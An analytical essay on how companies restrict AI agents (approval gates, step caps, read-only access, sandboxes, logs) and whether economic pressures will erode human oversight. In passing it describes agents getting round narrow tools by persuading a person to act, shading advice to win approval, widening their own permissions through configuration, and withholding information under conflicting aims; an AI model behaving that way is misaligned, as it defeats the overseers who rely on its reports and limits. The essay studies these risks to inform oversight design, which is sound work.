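# Do companies limit autonomous AI agents to keep oversight, and will the limits last?

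## What a firm restricts, what it gives up and what it can still see

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by running code, changing files or sending messages. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, but they often don't let agents do everything they could. A company may cap the number of steps an agent takes, block its access to some systems, or require a person's approval before certain actions. One reason is oversight, since people want to see what the agent is doing and be able to correct it. But an agent that has to wait for a person, or can't open a database, gets less done. That raises the question of what companies gain in return for the lost work, and whether they will keep the limits as agents improve.

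Microsoft sells an agent called Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses faults in the servers and applications that a customer runs on Microsoft's cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) *Run modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes two settings for what the agent does when, for example, an application slows down because it is short of memory. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a restart, warns that the restart may take the application down for 30 to 60 seconds, and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application at once and reports what it did.

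The value of requiring approval for a restart depends on whether a restart is the right remedy, and it may not be. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fault-diagnosis systems, describes a similar case. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, payment calls slow down, the checkout system retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. A restart helps for a while, but only rolling back the release removes the fault. An engineer who has to approve the restart has a chance to ask about the release, but may not take it. Without the approval step, the service recovers sooner, but the leak comes back and the restart has cleared the memory that somebody might have wanted to inspect.

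The customer chooses what the agent can reach as well as which actions need approval. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent with Reader permissions can look at logs and measurements but cannot restart anything, while a Privileged one can. A Reader agent that needs to act must borrow an administrator's rights for that one operation. This holds even in Autonomous mode, so an agent set to act alone may still have to wait for a person. A customer could also easily have less review than it thinks. Review mode requires approval only for operations that change the cloud infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts to chat channels without approval unless the customer adds separate rules. Microsoft also lists Review as the default for the agent as a whole, but Autonomous as the default for incident plans and scheduled tasks.

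Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person must approve, correct or redirect it. Permissions are the systems and data the agent can technically access and the actions it can technically take. Legibility is how well people in the organization can see, understand and reconstruct what an agent did and why. Oversight is using that knowledge to approve, stop, correct or reverse what the agent does. Forgone capability is the useful work an agent could do but does not because of its limits.

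None of these is a measure of how clever the model is. Zhao and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of authority, and rank systems by the most they do without a new human decision: score data that someone hands them, recommend a diagnosis, run their own read-only investigation, carry out an action that a person has approved, or carry out pre-approved reversible actions alone. Of the 22 systems built on language models that they audited, 14 only recommended, six investigated without being able to change anything, and two could make changes. (These are systems from the research literature up to August 2026, so the count is no guide to what companies run.)

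Giving an AI less autonomy also doesn't automatically make it easier to monitor. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026), an economic model of how providers design AI products, treats an AI's autonomy and the tools for directing and watching it as separate dimensions. A hospital's claims-review system could have templates, logs and permission settings and still need human approval for each claim. A customer-service agent could edit records and close routine cases alone while its users had almost no way to monitor it. Among 35 AI products and deployments that Caro-Burnett documented in May 2026, those with richer tools tended to have more autonomy. The scores for tools and autonomy had a correlation of 0.55 overall and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones. These numbers are illustrative, because Caro-Burnett chose the examples and scored them with ChatGPT's help, and the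 "tools" score also covers things like input forms. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a firm must limit an agent's autonomy to see what it does.

### The means of restriction

A limit can make an agent less likely to do harm, reduce the damage when harm happens, or make the agent's conduct easier to understand. A firm can accept the drawbacks of a limit and get only one of these benefits.

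A *structured workflow* is a sequence of steps that people fix in advance, within which the agent completes each step. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and surveys of developers conducted between April and November 2025, describes an insurance agent that always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The fixed order lowers the chance of harm because the agent cannot take actions nobody planned for. It also improves legibility, because a reviewer knows what should have happened at each stage. It does not reduce the harm from a wrong answer within a step. The firm also gives up solutions that nobody foresaw. For example, a server agent whose workflow goes straight from "memory is high" to "restart" never traces the problem to the faulty release.

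There is some dispute over whether a fixed sequence of steps counts as an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the word only for systems that plan, act, observe the result and repeat. By that definition, the insurance system is an agent only if its steps include such a loop.

*Step caps* make the agent stop after a set number of actions, or a set time, until a person lets it continue. They mainly limit damage. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for agents that run server clusters, gives the example of a repair loop that repeatedly restarts a service, and proposes limiting it with rate limits, spending budgets and automatic cut-outs. Caps also make harm somewhat less likely, since small error rates compound over a long run of actions. But they can't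 prevent harm that takes only one step, such as deleting a database. A cap guarantees that someone has a chance to check on the agent, but it doesn't record what the agent did.

*Read-only access* lowers the chance of direct damage the most, since the agent cannot change the system it is examining. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has a server agent that writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live service. The restriction barely limits diagnosis, which is mostly reading. For that reason, the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) lets agents read without approval. But read-only access does not make an agent's reasoning easier to follow. An agent can read a thousand log files and give a confident but wrong diagnosis without showing how it reached it. An agent that can read confidential data and also send messages can still leak that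 data.

*Narrow tools* replace a general command line with a short list of permitted operations. They lower the chance of harm by removing whole classes of action, and the rules can be quite specific. In Podala Narasimha's design, for example, an agent may change how many copies of a program are running but may not set the number to zero. Narrow tools probably also make an agent's actions easier to follow, since a person can read "restart the payment service" faster than a page of improvised code. But an agent may find a way around the limits. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* pointed out in December 2023 that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it.

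An *approval gate* is a point at which an action waits for a person's consent. It lowers the chance of harm by the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops, but does not reduce the damage from those that get through. Through the gate, the firm sees only the gated actions and as much of their background as the screen shows. OpenAI warned that people who must approve many actions decide quickly and with less thought, so much depends on which actions the firm gates. On the *PegasusAI Studio* platform, "approve" is the middle of three settings, between "assist" and "autopilot". It lets the agent edit files in the user's own project without asking, but the agent must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change to its own configuration file could widen its permissions.

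A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which an agent's actions cannot reach real systems. It limits the damage from errors, which lets a firm tolerate more of them, but it doesn't make errors less likely. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, the one team that let its agent explore freely did so only inside a sandbox, with automated tests on its output. A person can inspect the finished result before release, which helps legibility a little, though how the agent arrived at it may stay obscure.

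*Logs*, by contrast, let people see what an agent did but don't prevent any of it. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the system records every repair the server agent makes, including which identity acted, the exact operation, the time, the diagnosis that triggered it and the result. By the time anyone reads the record, the agent has already restarted the application. OpenAI recommended such a ledger as a lighter alternative to approval, one that covers many more actions without slowing the agent much, and added that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. A log of an irreversible mistake is useful mainly for investigating it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that drafting an email needs looser control than sending one, and that work that is easy to verify needs less trust than open-ended research.

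Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues for a lighter approach, in which effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action. That seems right, provided someone reads the log while there is still time to intervene.

### When an approval gate pays

Every one of these limits forgoes some capability, and companies accept the exchange knowingly; Pan and colleagues found them trading capability for controllability. Too much supervision cancels the benefit of having an agent and too little exposes the firm, as MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* sums up a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 respondents. True enough, but it does not tell anyone where to stop. For approval gates a simple rule does. A gate pays when

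q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, q is the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops), and c is the cost of review and delay per action. The left side is the average loss that the gate prevents each time the agent stops at it.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions (q = 0.8), a harmful action costs $500 (L), and each review costs $5 (c). If 2% of actions are harmful, the gate saves 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $8 per action, which is more than the $5 it costs. If 1% are harmful, it saves only $4. The gate breaks even when the harm rate is c / (q × L) = 5 / 400, or 1.25%. So if an agent improves from one harmful action in 50 to one in 100, the gate is no longer worth its cost, even though each harmful action is as expensive as before. If reviewers tire and q drops to 0.4, the break-even rate rises to 2.5%.

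An earlier version of the rule comes from factory inspection. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, a manufacturer should inspect either every incoming part or none. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy newsletter from SPC for Excel, explains that a manufacturer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later. A television maker in Deming's example paid $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set, so break-even was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all and wasted $17.76 on every set. In a department store, where a check cost $0.25 and a mistake $500, break-even was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was right. Deming's version assumes perfect inspection, but the rule for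 agents includes q because the people who review them miss things.

Reviewing either every action or none is best only if one action's harm does not depend on the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops that assumption. Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action, c the cost of a review, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When h is less than c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / (2βh), provided that this falls between 0 and 1. If h is a third of c and β is about 1.3, the share is 0.78, so the firm would review roughly one action in five, where the all-or-nothing rule would review none. The model is conceptual and not based on data, but it is plausible that spreading errors justify more review, since an agent that builds on its own unchecked mistakes makes the later ones more harmful.

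Rare catastrophes are harder to account for, because L is an average that a firm will usually estimate from mishaps it has had. In the invented case with p at 1%, the gate saved $4 and failed the test. If one harmful action in a thousand also destroys a customer database, at a cost of $1 million, the average loss rises from $500 to about $1,500, and the gate saves $12 and passes. The result changes because of an event that happens once in 100,000 actions, which the firm may well never have seen. OpenAI's 2023 paper described this trap, in which agents do well on average and competitors under pressure miss or ignore the rare failures that matter.

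L also covers only the firm's own loss. If a leaked record costs the company $500 and its customers another $1,500, a gate at p = 1% saves the company $4 and saves the company and its customers $16 in total, and a company that counts only its own money will remove it. Reid and colleagues add that when agents from different organizations deal with one another, some failures are beyond any single organization's controls, so the firm may be unable to prevent the harm even if it wants to.

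Reviewing an agent's proposals also lets a firm estimate p, a benefit the rule leaves out. Microsoft, for example, advises customers to start in Review mode, observe the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous the kinds of action they consistently approve. Under Deming's method, even a manufacturer that should otherwise inspect nothing has to sample enough parts to know that the supplier's process is still stable, and an agent's process may change whenever the firm installs a new model. At 20 proposals a day, four weeks of review yields 560 cases, which is enough to detect a harm rate of 1% but far too few to detect one of 1 in 100,000. Some factories were never able to stop full inspection. In 1985, Emmanuel Papadakis examined Deming's criterion against manufacturing cases and found several in which the process hadn't improved enough, even over a long period, for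 inspection to end.

Will agents be like those factories? The limits may last if failures stay costly and hard to foresee and firms deliberately keep people in the process. Firms may drop the limits if better agents push p below break-even and competitors won't wait for approvals that seldom catch anything. Or better engineering may remove the trade-off, if precise permissions, sandboxes and automated checks let an agent do more while the firm sees as much as before.

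## The case that the limits will last

Companies may keep people in charge of AI agents as a matter of policy, and not just because today's agents make mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that, among the teams they interviewed, even systems built for outside customers usually leave a human expert to verify the output, and they think this choice may be deliberate. If so, better models won't automatically end the practice, because someone in the company still has to answer for the result. Owners have long had the final say over employees who knew more than they did.

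Economists explain that habit by noting that people who act for others often know more than those they act for and want something slightly different. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling examined the resulting losses, known as agency costs. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls it the classic paper on the subject. The owner pays to monitor the subordinate, the subordinate goes to some expense to reassure the owner, and the subordinate still makes some choices the owner would not have made. An owner who makes every decision avoids those choices but decides with less information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, attribute the idea of this trade-off between loss of control and loss of information to Jensen and Meckling's later work.

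Companies usually hold agency costs down with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that people can't interpret. Instructions can't cover every case either. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This leaves open whether the agent may use any platform and when it must ask first. Nobody can list every such question in advance, but the user can settle who decides when one comes up. That right to decide matters more if incentives, monitoring and enforcement work poorly.

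### What the last word is worth

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when an owner should keep the right to decide. They call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. Top executives who rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose have formal authority but leave real authority to the divisions.

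In their model, an owner and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects. (Economists call them the principal and the agent, where "agent" means anyone who acts for another.) The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be very bad, so someone who has learned nothing does better to choose no project than to pick at random. The owner has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. The owner's favorite project yields a profit of B. The subordinate also has a favorite, perhaps because it is easier or better for a career. In the simplest version, the subordinate's favorite is also the owner's with probability α, and is otherwise worth nothing to the owner.

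Suppose the owner keeps formal authority. An owner who knows the projects picks the best one and gets B. If only the subordinate knows them, the owner accepts the subordinate's proposal, since a project that is probably good beats no project. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the owner gets on average

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the owner delegates, a subordinate who knows the projects picks their own favorite. The owner's knowledge helps only when the subordinate has learned nothing and takes the owner's suggestion. The average is then

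eαB + (1 − e)EB

If B is 100, E is 0.3, e is 0.6 and α is 0.8, keeping authority gives 30 + 33.6 = 63.6 and delegating gives 48 + 12 = 60. The difference of 3.6 comes entirely from cases where both people know the projects and disagree, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2. So keeping authority gives E × e × (1 − α) × B more than delegating. This is the same formula as the rule for approval gates, with E as the catch rate q, e × (1 − α) as the chance p of an unsuitable proposal, and B as the loss L.

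Aghion and Tirole's main explanation for why owners delegate is that a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so delegation raises e. If it raises e from 0.6 to 0.9 and E stays at 0.3, the owner gets 72 + 3 = 75, compared with 63.6 from keeping control. At that level of E, the owner does better by delegating once e passes about 0.67. In the full model, an owner who has delegated also investigates less, but with e at 0.9 the owner would still get 72 even if E fell to zero.

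Another reason is that people have to want the job. Some decisions, such as what to wear or how to cut one's hair, matter a lot to an employee and very little to the employer. An employer who leaves those decisions to employees can pay them less or ask for more control over other things.

### When the subordinate is software

Neither reason obviously applies to an AI agent. Nobody has to persuade it to take the job, and a rejected proposal need not make it work less hard on the next task. If the agent's effort, e, stays the same whoever decides, the owner never loses by keeping the final decision, because E × e × (1 − α) × B can't be negative. An owner who doesn't want to investigate a proposal can approve it anyway.

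This is a better argument for lasting limits than the unreliability of current models, because it still holds as models improve. If a new model raises e from 0.6 to 0.9 while its proposals suit the company as often as before, the value of the last word rises from 3.6 to 5.4 per decision, because the agent makes more proposals and some of them are still wrong for the company. The value falls only if α rises, meaning that the agent's choices match the company's more closely, or if the people in charge can no longer judge the proposals.

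The model may also understate the value of control, because it treats an unsuitable project as worth nothing, when a mistake such as deleting a database causes a loss. If an unsuitable project costs the owner 100, the last word in the first example is worth 7.2, twice as much as when such a project is worth nothing. Aghion and Tirole set full delegation aside where a subordinate could impose very bad decisions.

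Limits can still lower e by keeping the agent from finding things out. A server agent that can't see the history of software releases won't trace a memory leak to a faulty release, however hard it works. If access to the history raises e to 0.9 and the company still makes the final decision, the company gets 30 + 50.4 = 80.4, more than the 63.6 it gets with tight access or the 75 it gets by delegating. An owner may have to choose between authority and initiative with a human employee, but may be able to have both with software by giving the agent broad access to information and keeping the final decision.

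The economics supports some limits much more than others. Approval requirements for consequential actions could last a long time. Tight limits on how many steps an agent may take to investigate, or on which harmless records it may read, look much harder to justify, because they leave the agent less informed without giving anyone more control over the decision.

A company can also keep the final say without approving each action beforehand. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without permission and the owner can step in later, at a cost. If reversing a project costs $50, the owner would do it for a preferred alternative worth $200 but not for one worth $20. For an AI agent, the company would need a log of the agent's actions and a way to undo them instead of an approval gate. It could therefore remove most of its gates and still hold formal authority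 over everything it can reverse in time.

In one respect, software makes human control harder to sustain. Aghion and Tirole found that a company should keep its managers somewhat overloaded, because a busy boss interferes less and subordinates who know this show more initiative. An overloaded person supervising AI agents also checks fewer proposals, but gets no extra initiative in return if the agents' effort doesn't depend on how often the supervisor interferes. Tomašev and colleagues think it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. If the number is small, companies will need a lot of people to keep the final say over what their agents do.

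All of this assumes that the agent has no stake in who decides. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present agents, though they can still behave in ways people don't want, arguably have no hidden agenda. They expect that to change once agents act for different people and companies. A company would have more reason to keep authority over an agent with conflicting aims, but would also find that authority harder to use. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests are far from the boss's may hold back information that would help the boss investigate.

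### Advice, caps and loans

An owner who keeps the decision often has to ask someone else for the facts. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a result less favorable to human control. He found that an owner does better to delegate the decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the owner's uncertainty.

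An invented example shows why. The right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. Only the subordinate knows the figure, and always wants to spend $10,000 more. If the owner delegates the decision, every project gets $10,000 too much. If the owner asks for the figure instead, the subordinate adds $10,000 to it. The owner expects this and subtracts it, so the subordinate adds more, and soon the owner can't rely on exact figures. The most the subordinate can credibly convey is whether the right budget is above or below $30,000. The owner then spends $65,000 if it is above and $15,000 if it is below, and the typical error (the root mean square) is about $17,600. Delegating is better because the error is only $10,000. But if the subordinate wanted an extra $30,000, no useful message would get through, and the owner would do slightly better to spend $50,000 every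 time than to delegate.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the owner worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An approval gate is a veto, so the finding would apply to gates if agents shaded their advice, as Dessein's subordinate does, to get a decision they prefer. If an agent instead reports the right budget as it finds it, the owner has the information and can keep the decision, so the case for delegating disappears. However, an agent that had learned in training to win approval might shade its proposals much as an ambitious employee does.

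Even people are more honest than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, managers and workers chose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the manager 10 and the worker 120, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could either ask the worker for a message and then choose a project, or let the worker choose from the projects the manager allowed.

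Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched their managers', and distorted it mainly when they didn't. Managers often kept the decision and relied on what workers told them. They did not consistently delegate more when interests matched better, but those who delegated allowed fewer projects when conflict was more likely. Some of the reluctance to delegate may have little to do with money, since other experiments that Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite suggest people value making decisions for its own sake. Managers who are reluctant to delegate to employees for that reason may well be reluctant to delegate to software too.

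The same experiment gives a rough idea of when restrictions should end. A manager who delegates and wants the highest average payoff should allow all three projects if the chance of a shared interest is above 70%. Between about 52% and 70%, the manager should forbid the project the worker prefers in the situation where their interests conflict. Below that, the manager should allow only one project, which is hardly delegation. The forbidden project is the best one for both in one of the situations without conflict, so once conflict is rare enough, forbidding it loses the manager more than it saves. A restriction that makes sense for a badly aligned agent can therefore lower the average payoff from a well-aligned one, however capable either of them is.

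Some restrictions are light enough to keep for longer. *Relational Delegation*, by Alonso and Matouschek, finds that threshold delegation is almost always best for subordinates whose aims differ only slightly from the owner's. Under threshold delegation, the subordinate decides freely up to a set limit, like a clerk who may approve refunds below a certain amount. In the budget example, a cap of $90,000 lowers the typical error under delegation from $10,000 to about $9,300. The improvement is small, but the cap leaves most decisions unchanged and no one has to review them. The best cap also rises as aims converge, to $99,000 for a subordinate who wants only $1,000 extra.

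Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that nobody can permanently give away decision rights inside a company. The boss keeps formal authority and can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so the subordinate's rights are more like a loan. Bosses who lend these rights have to resist taking them back whenever a decision looks wrong. They hold back when they value the subordinate's future cooperation more than getting their way this time.

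A company has no such promise to keep with an AI agent. It can let the agent restart servers alone in March and take the permission back in April without losing the agent's goodwill. On this view, a company that gives its agents more autonomy has not necessarily given up control, and counting the actions that run without approval would make the change look more permanent than it is. Taking the permission back may still be hard, for example if the engineers who used to restart the servers have moved to other work and nobody is left to do it.

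### When the last word is empty

The whole argument depends on E, the chance that the people in charge know enough to disagree. If E is zero in the first example, the owner gets 48 whether it keeps authority or delegates. The right to decide is then worth nothing, and the company would save money by dropping it if using it costs anything.

Ordinary pressures such as overload and urgency push E down. Aghion and Tirole considered a boss who investigates a proposal while the opportunity it offers is running out. The less time the boss has, the more cursory the investigation, and a boss who trusts the subordinate enough approves without looking. An engineer who has to approve a repair during an outage is in much the same position.

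A boss who knows very little can still benefit from formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the worst outcomes. Aghion and Tirole show that this works if the boss can verify the evidence. An engineer might not know whether an agent's plan for moving a database is the best one, but could insist on a tested backup first instead of accepting the agent's assurance that the data is safe.

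A harmless but wrong proposal is harder to protect against. An administrator who has to approve a restart can stop it, but may never learn that rolling back a release was the better repair. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system that lists the options and describes their trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off.

Company rules can have the same effect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two ways to use identical AI recommendations. In one, staff can question them and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, they become default assignments, and employees have to justify doing anything else. People can overrule the system in both cases, but in the second only disagreeing takes effort, so the recommendations carry more authority without any change to the software.

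If the person who approves an agent's actions loses real authority, it may pass to another person rather than to the AI. According to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), it passes to whoever designs and configures the agent, and the agent has no interest in gaining authority for its own sake. The claim about the agent's interests seems too confident, given the doubts that Tomašev and colleagues raise, but the point about configuration holds either way. The person who decides what a server agent looks at first, and which repairs it may suggest, shapes hundreds of later decisions that someone else formally makes. A company that watches its approval gates closely but lets anyone edit the agent's instructions therefore leaves the more important control unprotected.

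A company can't change some of the configuration. Park points out that the vendor trains the model toward values such as safety and honesty before any customer sees it, and that customers can adjust their prompts and workflows but not that training. Park tested how the training affects advice, using 20 business scenarios with two options each and changing the context to give the model a legitimate reason to switch. A version of Meta's Llama with such training was much less able to change its recommendation than the version without it, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some rigidity is welcome, since a customer wouldn't want a model that recommends something dangerous under pressure. But the training also narrows the range of legitimate recommendations, and a manager who chooses among an AI's suggestions may not know which options are missing.

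The obvious remedy is a second opinion that doesn't come from the AI. In the method Dixon (2026) describes in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, the company runs an independently validated process alongside the AI and takes a weighted average of the two recommendations. If the AI recommends putting 40% of a fund into bonds, the other process recommends 20%, and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund puts in 25%. The weight changes with the AI's record and the risk involved, and the AI's stated confidence doesn't by itself raise it. In simulations, Dixon's method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled every decision toward the other process did better.

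Averaging works for portfolios, but it can't settle whether an agent should restart a server, because the agent either restarts it or doesn't. A second process still helps there, because it gives people an alternative that the AI didn't choose for them and so keeps E above zero. But it costs money every year, and it will change the decision less often as the AI gets better.

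## The case that the limits will be dropped

The argument that firms will drop their limits has three steps. First, as agents make fewer mistakes, each check changes fewer decisions and prevents less harm but costs the same, which makes it an obvious thing to cut. Second, people can't check work as fast as machines produce it. Third, a firm that stops checking produces more, so its rivals have to stop too. If all three steps hold, even firms that would like to keep their limits will drop them.

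### Fewer mistakes to catch

In the earlier approval gate example, a $5 review prevented $8 of loss when 2% of actions were harmful. The same review would prevent $2 of loss if 0.5% of actions were harmful, and 40 cents if 0.1% were.

Reviewers can also introduce errors, for example by changing a correct figure to a wrong one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents, and the rule can account for these errors. Review is worth its cost only if it lowers the error rate by more than c / L, the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If c / L is 1% and 0.3% of reviewed items are still wrong, the machine's error rate must be above 1.3% to justify review. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.2% and people still leave 0.3% wrong, review adds errors, and the firm should drop it even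 if it is free. In Aghion and Tirole's model, keeping the final decision never hurts the owner, but that model doesn't include reviewers who introduce errors.

Employees may stop checking an AI's work long before their firm stops requiring checks. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The benefit of checking shrinks in proportion to the AI's error rate, but checking is as much work as before. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker who scores 0.5 for both checking ability and efficiency puts in 67% of full checking effort when the AI is right 65% of the time, 26% when it is right 80% of the time, and none above 87.5%. The employer would want full effort even at 90%, and some effort until about 98%, because it loses more from a failure and bears less of the burden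 of checking. Between 87.5% and about 98%, the firm still requires checks but the worker doesn't do them.

A firm that must meet a fixed reliability standard may respond differently to unreliable human review than one that weighs costs. *READY or Not* (2026) tested policies for deciding which cases a company's agent handles alone and which go to a person. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 318 of 496 policies met their targets, but 311 of those did so by sending every case to a person. Under a strict standard, less reliable reviewers can therefore lead a firm to send more cases to people or not deploy the agent.

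The first step also assumes that the loss from a mistake stays the same, but it may rise, because a firm that trusts an agent more is likely to give it wider permissions. Suppose the share of harmful actions halves from 2% to 1%, but the agent can now change billing records and the average loss rises from $500 to $1,500. The gate then prevents $12 in losses per action, up from $8.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, works out how far this can go. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Better AI raises output, but if the firm's access controls are poor, it also gets more access and so raises the damage from a breach. Unless breach losses are small, the best level of deployment is

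θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the organization is to use it, and λ is how severe a breach would be. If μ is 5 and λ is 4, the firm deploys 3 units at a capability of 1, 2 units at a capability of 4, 3 at 9, and 6 at 16. As the AI improves, the firm becomes more cautious at first and then less so. The caution is therefore temporary, though it could last a long time where breaches are severe. It disappears sooner if the firm learns to give a capable agent only the access it needs. Choi's model is about how widely firms deploy AI, so it is better evidence about restrictions in general than about human approval.

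### Checking becomes the scarce input

An engineer who needs three minutes per proposal can review 160 in an eight-hour day. A firm can double its agents' output by paying for more computing power, but it then needs another engineer for every 160 extra proposals a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that agents can produce code faster than the people with authority to accept it can judge it. The amount of code that passes human review also doesn't show how closely anyone read it. Reid and colleagues call the problem "oversight saturation" and warn that it can exist for some time before a failure reveals it. Hiring enough people to avoid it may defeat the purpose of using agents, since their main attraction, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, is that they work autonomously.

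Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this mismatch. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Every task has a cost of automating it and a cost of checking the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second is

w × t / S

where w is the wage of the expert who checks, t is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad venture-capital investment only after years, and the person who approved the investment is answerable for it all that time. A firm automates a task if a machine can do it for less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if that costs less than B, the most it is willing to spend.

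Suppose it is practical for people to check only the easiest half of all tasks. If agents can do the easiest 40%, people can check everything they do. Once agents can do the easiest 80%, three-eighths of their work is impractical to check, even though people are no worse at checking than before. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

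The example assumes that tasks that are hard to automate are also slow to check. If the checkable tasks were instead spread evenly across all levels of difficulty, the amount of uncheckable work the agents did would grow, but it would remain half of their total work throughout.

Checking could also get more expensive, because people learn to check by doing routine work, and agents are taking over that work. In the simplest version of the model, if routine work halves and no other practice replaces it, experience eventually halves too and each check costs twice as much. The remaining experts' corrections also help train the next agents to work without them. As failures become rarer, it gets harder for people to keep their skills. In one calibration in *The Institutional Window* (2026), radiologists would have to stay actively engaged in 92% of cases to keep theirs, or 67% if checking correct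 AI output taught them half as much as dealing with its failures.

A firm could refuse to deploy agents on work it can't check. Catalini and colleagues argue that it often won't, because it gets the savings now and bears only part of the losses later. In their sketch of the decision, the firm minimizes

cost of checking + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × N

N is the amount of work agents do, s is the share people check, and τ is how well the agents' aims match people's. The last term is the amount of bad work that nobody checked, multiplied by ℓ, the firm's cost per unit. With 1,000 tasks, s at 0.5 and τ at 0.9, there are 50 bad unchecked tasks. If each costs the firm $500, it stands to lose $25,000 and has good reason to check more. A firm that bears none of the cost will check as little as it can. Firms also have a reason to wait for one another, since each firm's checking produces tools and lessons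 that the others can use.

The same formula weakens the claim that scale alone will end human checking. A larger N means more bad work, so a firm that pays for its failures has more reason to check as it adds agents. Unchecked deployment becomes profitable when ℓ is low. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to keep hiring expert checkers where failures are expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defense, though the experts will only be able to read a sample of the work. The paper is theoretical and leaves the full treatment of the firm's decision to a later version. It identifies the conditions needed for firms to stop checking but doesn't measure whether they hold.

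Catalini and colleagues name three forces that could counter the drift. The first is observability, meaning tools that condense an agent's behavior into something an expert can judge quickly, ideally with tamper-evident records. The second is simulated practice, which could give people the experience they used to get from routine work. The third is "graceful degradation", a limit on autonomy in which agents are designed to fall back on cautious behavior when oversight is weak.

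They also propose a cap on deployment that loosens as agents improve. In the example above, a firm willing to tolerate 10 bad unchecked tasks would stop at 200 tasks instead of 1,000. If τ rose to 0.99, it could raise the cap to 2,000. So even on this account, some limits could last if they depended on how good the agents are.

### When machines monitor better than people

A firm that is short of human checkers may give the checking to machines as well. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates its own advice by scanning the tax code. Its directors have to decide whether human tax specialists should check the updates. Fagan argues that once the software is better than the specialists, the directors could probably meet their legal duties without them. They would only have to make sure that the software stayed better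 than people, which might take little more than confirming that it was up to date.

Fagan also applies this to monitoring, which is the hardest part of the argument for anyone who expects human control to last. If a machine is better than people at both proposing actions and spotting bad proposals, a person who overrules it will usually be wrong, so there is little value in giving people the final decision.

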